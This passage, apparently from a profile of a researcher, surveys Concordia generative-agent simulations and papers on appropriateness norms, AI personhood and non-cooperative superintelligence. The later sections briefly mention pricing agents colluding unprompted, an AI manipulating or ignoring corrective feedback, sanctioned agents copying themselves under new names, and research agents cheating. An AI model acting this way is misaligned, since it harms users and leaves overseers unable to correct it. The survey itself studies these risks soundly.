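2. **Memory.** Bob's components retrieve related memories. He borrowed the car and skidded on ice, he has always repaid his friends, and he is short of money this month.
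3. **Context.** The language model uses these memories to answer the three questions. A friend is asking Bob to make good a loss while others listen. Bob is proud of paying his debts. A person like that would pay something now and promise the rest.
4. **Action.** The program joins the answers into one text and asks what Bob does next. The language model writes that Bob hands Alice £50 and promises the rest by Friday.
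5. **Outcome.** The Game Master's money component shows that Bob has only £40, so he can't pay £50. The Game Master decides that Bob empties his wallet, gives Alice £40 and repeats his promise. It then moves £40 from his balance to hers.
6. **New observations.** Alice and the friend beside her receive a description of what happened. The fourth friend is asleep by the fire and receives nothing.

When Alice takes her turn, Bob's promise is in her memory and may affect whether she trusts him on Friday. Nobody had to program a rule about promises or assign them a value.

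Steps 3 to 6 repeat one basic operation, which is to assemble some text and let the language model continue it. If p is the language model, m an agent's memory and z the current statements of its components, then

component i: zᵢ ~ p( · | fᵢ(z, m) )

action: a ~ p( · | f(z) )

Each f is a piece of code that arranges the text into a prompt, and "~" means the result is a random draw from the model's possible continuations. The Game Master generates events and observations in the same way, from its own components. Two runs of the same scene can therefore end differently.

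This text also serves as a record. If Bob had punched Alice, a researcher could read the context that led to it and judge whether a punch was a reasonable continuation of that text. If it was, the fault would lie in the components, and if not, in the language model, though the record would not explain what happened inside the model.

### Concordia as a game engine

By 2025 people were using such simulations for quite different purposes. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) described a second version of Concordia, modelled on game engines such as Unity, which studios use to build many different games.

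In the new design, every participant is an "entity", which is little more than a name and a set of components. The Game Master is an entity too, so a user can change how it works by swapping its components. An entity can also be a company or a court. It can have many components that supply context but has exactly one that chooses the action, so a user can easily compare two ways of deciding while keeping everything else the same.

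The design separates the work of engineers, who write components such as one for social norms, from that of designers, who combine existing components into a scene, often without writing new ones. Designers can also choose whether entities act in turn, all at once, or whenever they like, as people do on social media.

The paper adapts a classification of role-playing games by the game designer Ron Edwards to distinguish three purposes. The pub scene could serve any of them:

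- **An Evaluationist** wants to compare AI systems. Every system would get the same quarrel and the same starting money, and a fixed rule would score the settlement.
- **A Dramatist** wants a good story. The Game Master might let Alice know something about the crash that Bob doesn't, and reveal it at the worst moment.
- **A Simulationist** wants to learn about the real world, so what matters is whether real friends would settle the quarrel this way.

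The paper argues that one library can support all three, but that a single scene can't serve them equally well. For example, a twist that improves the story makes the scene a worse model of real quarrels. The paper doesn't test this software design argument with an experiment.

### The Concordia contest

The main Evaluationist project so far is a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The contest drew 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

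The contest used Melting Pot's approach of testing agents with unfamiliar partners. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new ones, drawn from five environments:

| Environment | Problem |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to go together, and a pub may be closed |
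| Haggling | Merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | A strike can raise everyone's wages if enough workers join, but strikers give up pay |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own people satisfied |

All agents used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as the memory and the questions for the model, so nobody could win by paying for a better model.

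The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The organisers had labelled each scenario beforehand with the skills it seemed to require. Scores fell by an estimated 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Transcripts showed agents getting distracted, acting selfishly or losing track of their goals.

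The final round illustrates how much an agent's result depends on its partners. The five best agents and the baseline played one another. The agent that had ranked first came last, below the baseline, and the one that had ranked fourth won.

The low scores don't establish a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text, and it is far weaker than current models.

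### Simulated status symbols

The group's social-science models are the Simulationist side of Concordia. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) examines how an object becomes a status symbol. A common explanation, that expensive things signal wealth because poorer people can't afford to fake it, doesn't account for why one expensive thing catches on and another doesn't, or why cheap things such as slang and team colours can also be signals.

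In the simulation, agents live through five days. Each day they buy and sell in a market, go about their private lives, and then go on a first date. The two agents on a date can see what the other is wearing, and they talk for 80 turns. The conversation goes into their memories and can influence what they buy the next day.

With the dates included, demand and prices rose for luxury goods such as Rolex watches, and also for Labubu, a collectible toy that became famous only after the language model's training data ended. Demand for Labubu rose along with its price, which economists call a Veblen effect. Without the dates, prices stayed flat and agents bought far fewer status goods.

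The researchers ran two further tests to investigate the cause. The effect also appeared with invented products, so the model's training on text about famous brands can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers fixed prices at their initial level, purchases of status goods increased even more. In this simulation, demand spread through social contact and did not depend on rising prices. But the language model was also trained on a great deal of text about fashion and showing off, which could still affect the results with invented products.

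The group has also used Concordia to make existing theories precise enough to run. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) turned each of three competing theories of why people change their attitudes into a different series of reasoning steps for the agent. The theories include cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their beliefs to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency, and self-perception, the idea that people infer their attitudes from what they have done.

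### Does plausible text match real behaviour?

The main objection to all this is that a language model is good at writing what a person might plausibly do, which may not be what people actually do. Bob's offer of £40 makes sense in the story, but it isn't evidence of how real people behave after crashing a friend's car.

In the 2023 Concordia paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues largely accepted this. They wrote that there was no consensus on how to interpret such simulations, and that finding out when results carry over to real life should be the field's highest priority. They ranked results from real life as the best evidence, followed by controlled experiments, observational data, and agreement with existing theory. They also recommended rewording prompts to check that irrelevant details don't change the result, and retesting a model for each new research question. A simulation that only suggests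 what to study next needs less support than one that guides real decisions.

They also listed problems they could not solve. Language models are trained on many papers about the prisoner's dilemma, so their play may reflect those papers. The models may also reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of how its members live, a problem that is probably worse for minorities. It is also unclear how anyone could validate a simulation of a specific person.

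By this ranking, the status study has fairly weak support. It reproduces effects that economists and psychologists have already described, which shows that the proposed mechanism could cause them, but not that it does cause them among people.

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with human data. They started from the known problem that simulated people tend to be too alike and too agreeable, even when the prompt asks for variety. They attribute this partly to tuning language models on human feedback. So although a Concordia agent has no reward of its own, the rewards used to train its language model can still shape its character.

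To address this, they improved the program that writes the characters. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite code, produced new versions of the program across 500 rounds. Each version wrote groups of 25 characters, who answered questionnaires in Concordia, and the system kept the versions whose characters gave the most varied answers. They wanted to include rare kinds of people as well as typical ones, because an unusual user may be the one who exposes a fault in a product.

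The researchers then gave a standard personality questionnaire, which had not been used in the optimisation, to 100 characters from each method and compared their answers with those of 1,000 real people. Concordia's original generator covered 44.0% of the range of human answers, a set of characters based on US population statistics covered 51.5%, and the new generator covered 62.9%. About 98% of the new characters fell within the human range, so the added variety was mostly realistic.

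This is progress on one measure, but more than a third of the human range is still missing. What people say on a questionnaire can also differ from what they do. Paglieri and colleagues also put their characters in a car crash caused by a distracted driver. The older characters stayed polite and helpful even when their cars were badly damaged, while some of the new ones got angry. The test measured how varied the reactions were, but not how closely they matched those of real drivers.

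## Current role and published positions on AI

Vezhnevets is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to the speaker page of the Computational Climate Action Lab's *GenAI Research Retreat 2025*, where he ran Concordia training sessions. The page lists his interests as multi-agent systems, social cognition, cultural evolution and "computational social construction", which presumably means modelling how groups create things like norms and status. A June 2026 paper lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, London. Ryan Faulkner, a research engineer at the company, says he works in "the Concordia group led by Joel Leibo", and Vezhnevets probably does too.

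His published positions on AI come from joint papers, so his views are hard to separate from those of his co-authors. His doctoral thesis is the only work dblp lists under his name alone. He was first author of the two main Concordia papers, but Leibo was first author and Vezhnevets second on the four papers about appropriateness, moral disagreement and AI personhood. Rakshit Trivedi, an independent researcher, led the 2026 paper on superintelligence, on which Vezhnevets is fourth of five authors.

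### A theory of appropriateness

A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place from a customer-service representative. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain where such standards come from and why they change. Their theory is mostly about people, because people judge whether an AI has behaved appropriately.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* defines a behaviour as normative when it is "suggested by a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning". A sanction is any response that encourages or discourages a behaviour, from a prison sentence to a frown. A convention is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. "Generically" means the pattern applies to strangers in general.

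In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the example of a café queue, where waiting your turn is a norm because people glare at anyone who pushes in, much as others did before them. Two friends can decide between themselves what is acceptable in their friendship, but neither of them alone can change the rule about queues.

The definition does not require a norm to be useful or good. A pointless rule still counts if people regularly punish those who break it.

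Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain how people follow norms by treating the brain as if it contained something like a language model. A person takes in the situation and continues the pattern, in effect answering the same three questions as a Concordia agent. There are two kinds of norm:

- **Explicit norms** can be put into words, as laws can. A person has to call them to mind to use them, and the closest equivalent in a language model is a rule written in the prompt.
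- **Implicit norms**, such as how close to stand in conversation, are hard to state precisely. Experience builds them into the brain's network, as training builds habits into a model's weights.

This would explain why people usually behave appropriately even when distracted, yet often can't say why something is wrong. Implicit norms have no text that anyone can deliberately amend, as a legislature amends a law, but they can shift quickly once enough people start sanctioning behavior differently. This happened with smoking in public places well before comprehensive bans.

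The theory's main rival is rational choice, which explains behaviour as an attempt to maximise something, such as reward or utility. Such theories need payoffs fixed in advance, a requirement the group had already objected to when it introduced Concordia. Small changes to these payoffs can change the result dramatically. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion explains the same facts more simply and also explains where tastes come from. They treat rationality itself as a norm, which would explain why some academic disciplines prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative.

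The claim to simplicity is debatable. The theory doesn't need a table of payoffs, but it does need a network that has already learned a huge amount of human culture, including many of the norms the theory is meant to explain. The authors partly acknowledge this limitation, noting that their theory starts with adults who know their culture and explains less about how culture first arose or how children acquire it.

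### The quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a patchwork quilt rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly. The paper includes a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and don't represent Google DeepMind.

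They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would eventually agree on one set of values if they had enough time and information and were free of bias and coercion. They think this idea underlies much writing on alignment, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". They compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which geometers replaced to get different but still consistent geometries, and think AI safety can likewise do without convergence.

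They give empirical and practical reasons for dropping it. Many disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. Trying to build one correct set of values into AI could also become coercive towards anyone whose values don't fit. Societies already hold together without such agreement. Members of a legislature may disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws, because they follow the same procedures. The authors therefore want to ask an older question, "How can we live together?", instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

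The empirical reason is weaker than it looks, because convergence is a claim about ideal conditions that real debates never meet. Its defenders can always reply that people haven't reflected enough. The practical case doesn't depend on whether everyone would agree after perfect reflection, because developers are releasing AI to people who disagree now.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, objected that alignment researchers mostly worry about matching an AI's goals to human goals, which is different from finding an objective morality. Leibo replied that this was "part of the consensus we wrote the post in order to dispute", although people say they recognise the difference. The essay argues that talk of aligning AI with "human values" assumes a single coherent set of them.

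#### What they would build

A designer who doesn't know whether an assistant is talking to one person in a quiet library or a group in a casino has to choose behaviour that is acceptable in the stricter setting. Leibo and colleagues blame this for the bland style of many AI systems. A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem if it still had to be acceptable everywhere. They propose four design principles:

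1. Give the system information about its setting, such as the region, the people present and their roles. Much of this is personal data, so the system also needs strong privacy protections.
2. Let communities shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. Have the system keep learning from approval and disapproval, as people do.
4. Divide decisions among overlapping authorities, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators.

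One general model could still underlie many specialised systems. Its provider would maintain basic safety rules, and developers would adapt the rest.

#### Must some standards hold everywhere?

Some acts seem to be atrocities wherever they happen. If a community regards such an act as essential to its culture, most people would want to stop it rather than compromise. A person could accept nearly everything in the essay about manners, humour and religion but still want a few moral rules with no exceptions.

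The authors reply that their view "doesn't imply 'anything goes'". Societies that tolerate deep disagreement often depend on widely shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They support enforcing these standards as human inventions that protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. In the personhood paper, they add that one can criticise a harmful practice by showing the harm it does, without appealing to a universal principle.

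This answer allows for firm rules but doesn't fully meet the objection. Coexistence can be stable because one group is too weak to resist, and the essay itself lists coercion and the self-interest of the powerful among the things that keep a social order going. To condemn a peaceful but oppressive society, the authors need some standard other than preventing conflict. They could appeal to their own culture's norms, but the people who raise the objection want to say that the practice would be wrong even if no culture condemned it.

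Another difficulty is that an AI could be powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it. Leibo and colleagues answer that feedback should come from many independent sources and that institutions should stop any person, AI or coalition from gaining overwhelming power. They think this is more promising than trying to remove the desire for power from each system. But they don't explain how human institutions would restrain a system much more capable than the people running them.

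They also argue that disagreement affects even the goal of preventing human extinction. Almost everyone supports it in the abstract, but any concrete plan has to settle who bears the burden and which near-term sacrifices are acceptable. Some countries or companies may refuse to start unless others do, or leave the effort to others once a scheme exists.

### Personhood as a bundle of rights and duties

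The October 2025 paper on AI personhood applies the same approach to a legal question. Leibo and colleagues argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something it can identify and hold to account, rather than a hidden property that an AI either has or lacks. They base this on property rights, which people already divide up. For example, someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it.

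They illustrate the duties with ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore allows a claim against the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the judgment. An AI agent that earned enough to pay its own server bills could keep running after its owner died. If it then caused harm, a court could seize its funds or stop it from operating.

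The argument for rights draws on the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which gained legal personhood in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. Nobody had to show that it was conscious. Similarly, a family might want to protect an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, and proof that it felt no pain probably wouldn't persuade them to delete it.

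These cases call for different bundles of rights and duties. For an autonomous business agent, the authors suggest rights to keep existing, own property and make contracts, though it would not need a vote. Its duties would be to stick to its mandate, be transparent, avoid harm to the wider system and maintain itself.

A simpler rule would require every AI to have a responsible owner. The authors think this would often fail, because owners can die, hide, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent did. Where there is an owner, they suggest borrowing from Roman law. It let slave owners set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for business a slave conducted, and capped the owner's liability at the fund's value. The law could similarly require AI agents to carry registered capital or insurance.

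Punishing software raises a further problem, since a sanctioned agent might copy itself and return under a new name. The paper describes two possible defences:

- Each agent could have a permanent identity and a deposit that it loses if it misbehaves.
- An agent could be allowed to operate only within a network of supervisors and peers, who would share some of the consequences if it caused harm.

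The authors also warn against making AI seem too much like a person. Companies have commercial reasons to make companion chatbots seem dependent or vulnerable, and doing so can exploit users and start disputes over how people should treat the chatbots. The authors want policymakers to focus on reducing such conflict between people rather than on "the putative feelings of artifacts".

Anyone who thinks an AI might one day suffer will find this hard to accept. On that view, what happens to the AI is what matters, and its usefulness to others is a poor basis for deciding whether to protect it. The authors answer that consciousness doesn't settle the practical questions. For example, whether an AI can carry out a will fairly depends on whether it is competent, consistent and hard to manipulate.

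That answer works better for responsibilities than for protection. The paper notes that Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as legal persons. If a community's recognition makes someone a person, women and slaves did lack that status, and the authors can criticise their exclusion only from within another set of norms. The authors accept this and say there is no standpoint outside culture from which to judge. Critics think the excluded people already had a claim that others in their society failed to see.

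### Why a superintelligence built in isolation may not cooperate

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues ask what would happen if developers scaled up today's methods until they had an extremely capable problem solver. "Solipsistic" refers to a way of building AI that treats the rest of the world as a fixed source of data and feedback. The argument has five steps:

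1. **Developers train and test AI as if the world will not respond to it.** They use fixed collections of text, fixed reward models and fixed benchmarks.
2. **After release, the world does respond.** People change their habits, institutions rewrite their rules, and other AI systems adapt.
3. **The responses undermine what the system learned.** The harder it exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears.
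4. **The result may be stable but bad.** Groups can settle into several different arrangements, and leaving a poor one can be costly or impossible. The authors define cooperation as the process by which a society steers towards the better ones.
5. **Better prediction can't replace taking part in that process.** The system would have to foresee situations that have never existed, involving people who react to its forecasts. Even if it could, people may reject decisions that they had no chance to contest.

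The second and third steps have a simple mathematical form. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and it doesn't depend on the agent's policy, π. Once other actors respond to the policy, the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a), so data collected before the agent's release may no longer describe its environment.

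The paper's opening example involves AI assistants that make extra restaurant bookings for their users. Suppose 100 people want 60 tables and each makes one request, so each has a 60% chance. An assistant that sends three requests raises its user's chance to about 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If every assistant learns this trick, there are 300 requests for the same 60 tables, and each request has only a 20% chance. A user's chance of getting at least one table is then about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Some people hold two or three bookings, so about 11 tables stay empty while half the users have nowhere to eat. (The numbers are invented and treat requests as independent.)

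Vezhnevets and his co-authors think aligning individual systems isn't enough, because problems can arise even when each assistant does what its user asked. They also cite experiments in which pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Trivedi and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a single well-aligned system would be easier to make safe than many interacting ones. They reply that even a single system would have to operate among people, institutions and other software, so its designers would still have to deal with interaction. Another is that competition will eliminate uncooperative AI. They accept that selection can produce cooperation, but mainly where the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. AI agents are often anonymous, and their developers can retrain or replace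 them.

The fifth step is the weakest. Markets are hard to forecast partly because traders react to forecasts, but a system doesn't need perfect foresight to do well against others who adapt. The argument about legitimacy also depends on people still being able to resist or withdraw. A superintelligence that no longer needed their consent could ignore them, which would be worse than the failed coordination the paper describes. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that greater capability automatically brings cooperation, but it doesn't show that a very capable system couldn't learn to cooperate.

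Vezhnevets and his co-authors want developers to test AI among participants who adapt to it, to design institutions alongside AI systems, and to preserve people's skills and ability to make decisions. They describe Melting Pot and Concordia as steps towards such tests, but say no current method meets all their requirements.

### Cheating among research agents

In September 2026 the group turned to teams of AI agents that carry out research. dblp lists *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* with Davide Paglieri as first author and Vezhnevets as last, often the senior researcher's place. The subject fits the theory of appropriateness, in which reporting a cheat would be a form of sanction. A single case study can show that such behaviour occurs in one set-up, but researchers would need repeated runs with different agents, tasks and rewards to find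 out how common it is or what causes it.
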